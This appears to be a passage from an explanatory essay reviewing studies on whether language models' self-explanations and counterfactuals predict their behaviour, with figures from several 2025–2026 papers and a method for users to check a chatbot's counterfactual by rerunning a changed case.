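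In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in a mostly Muslim country don't commonly eat pork. This explanation is sensible and would lead a reader to expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly was not hard to find.

On general-knowledge questions with yes-or-no answers, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84% for GPT-4, compared with about 50% for guessing. It made little difference whether the model wrote its reasons before or after its answer. Even when GPT-4's explanation seemed to settle a question, readers were wrong 16 to 19% of the time.

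*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends the idea to longer outputs, such as summaries, where many texts would be acceptable. The reader infers a range of possible outputs instead of one answer, and the explanation is precise if the model's actual output falls within that range.

### Are the convincing explanations the accurate ones?

Chen and colleagues also asked people to judge how plausible the explanations were, based on their facts and logic. Plausibility had almost no relation to precision (the correlation was about 0.02 at most). This may partly be noise, because the study compared only four explanations of each question. Still, the result is not evidence that people can identify accurate explanations by how plausible they sound. So training a model to write explanations that people approve of may not make the explanations more accurate.

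Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes three qualities of an explanation: whether it reflects how the model reached its answer, whether it seems understandable, and whether it helps people achieve their goals.

Precision doesn't measure how much an explanation helped, since readers might have predicted the answers without it. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them.

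| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Confidence rose by more than a point. Accuracy rose by two percentage points, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations improve people's predictions, but their figures are better evidence that explanations make people surer of predictions that are often wrong.

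The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation helped readers predict GPT-4's next answer when it stated a criterion that the follow-up question also depended on, but gave them no basis for a prediction when the follow-up changed a condition it hadn't mentioned. Some people abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the next answer.

### A more favourable result

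Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence for these explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases involving topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Most pairs came from real datasets and differed in at most two features. Five other language models predicted the tested model's answer to the second case in each pair, with and without seeing its explanation of its first answer.

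The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, they have gained 9 of the 30 percentage points available, or 30%. With the 18 models' explanations, predictors gained between 11% and 37% of the available points, which was 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy.

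This is compatible with the failures in the 2025 test. An explanation that mentions a patient's age can help someone predict the answer for a much older patient without showing the age at which the answer would change. The causal explanations in the drink-driving experiments had the same limitation.

The researchers also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. In every family, the models' own explanations produced a larger gain, by 2 to 4 percentage points, which the researchers take as a sign that models have some private knowledge of how they decide. But the substitutes produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain without that knowledge, so an informed outsider could provide most of what makes these explanations useful.

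Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations did harm, leaving all five predictors with the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

The study's predictors were language models, so it doesn't show that people would gain as much. In Hong and Roth's experiment, an AI predictor's predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, and the explanations helped AI predictors far more than they helped the volunteers.

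### A chatbot that looks up the answer

A chatbot can present counterfactuals computed by other software instead of inventing its own. In *Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025), a separate neural network estimates a patient's risk of heart disease, and a standard search algorithm finds changes that would lower the estimate. A conversational agent based on GPT-4 Turbo then turns these changes into advice and answers questions about it. The search is limited to things a patient can change, and further checks are meant to remove advice that makes no medical sense, such as telling an overweight patient to exercise less.

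The counterfactual's numbers therefore come from running the risk model, but the agent's practical suggestions for reaching them do not. A lower risk estimate also does not guarantee a healthier heart, for the same reasons that apply to recourse in general.

Thirty-four people without technical knowledge of AI tried the system while playing the part of patients. Fourteen had little experience of chatbots, and the other 20 had used them before. In the three tasks, 28 participants identified the main reason for a patient's risk, 32 found ways to lower it, and 30 worked out the effect of a particular change. They found the advice clear and easy to follow. Nobody received the plain counterfactuals for comparison, so we can't tell how much the conversation added.

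Experienced users scored about 19% higher than novices on the tasks (p = .006). They asked more follow-up questions, and one tested the chatbot by asking what a ballpoint pen was for. About 65% of experienced users used the system's charts to check its recommendations, compared with 29% of novices. Novices more often thanked the chatbot and accepted what it had written. One trusted it because "I did not notice anything that could lead me to mistrust it".

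Bhattacharya and colleagues see signs of over-reliance here but acknowledge that they did not measure it directly. They noticed no false statements in the conversations, so a novice who accepted the advice without checking may have lost nothing. The percentages amount to 13 people out of 20 and 4 out of 14, a gap that could be due to chance. Novices reported only slightly more trust than experienced users, and that difference was not reliable either. Even so, people who don't check advice are unlikely to notice when it is wrong. In the fact-checking study, too, people with a written explanation opened fewer of the documents it was based on.

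### Running the changed case

Anyone with access to the chatbot can test its counterfactual in a few minutes. They can open a new conversation, enter the original case, and check that the answer is the same as before. Then they can change only what the counterfactual mentions and ask again. Repeating the test several times helps because a good counterfactual lies close to the boundary between two answers, where the chatbot's output is least stable.

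If the answer flips, a smaller change may work too. Suppose the chatbot refuses a £20,000 loan but says it would have approved £5,000, and a new conversation confirms this. The chatbot did not search for the smallest change, but the user can do so crudely by trying £12,500, the amount halfway between, and then repeatedly halving the gap between the largest approved loan and the smallest refused one. With the chatbot in the earlier example, which approves up to £17,000, four tries place the limit between £16,250 and about £17,190.

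A refused applicant usually can't do any of this, because she has no access to the lender's system and can't submit a false income to see what happens. The lender has the model and her data, so it has little excuse not to run the changed application for her before it sends the explanation.

Even people who have access may also be unable to check the chatbot's explanation by rerunning the case. The chatbot may have drawn on earlier conversations or documents that the user can't reproduce, or the company may have updated the model since. When the output is a long report instead of a yes or no, it may be hard to tell whether the answer has changed. And if a bank's customer-service chatbot is explaining why a separate credit model turned someone down, asking the chatbot again only tests the chatbot, so someone at the bank has to run the credit model.
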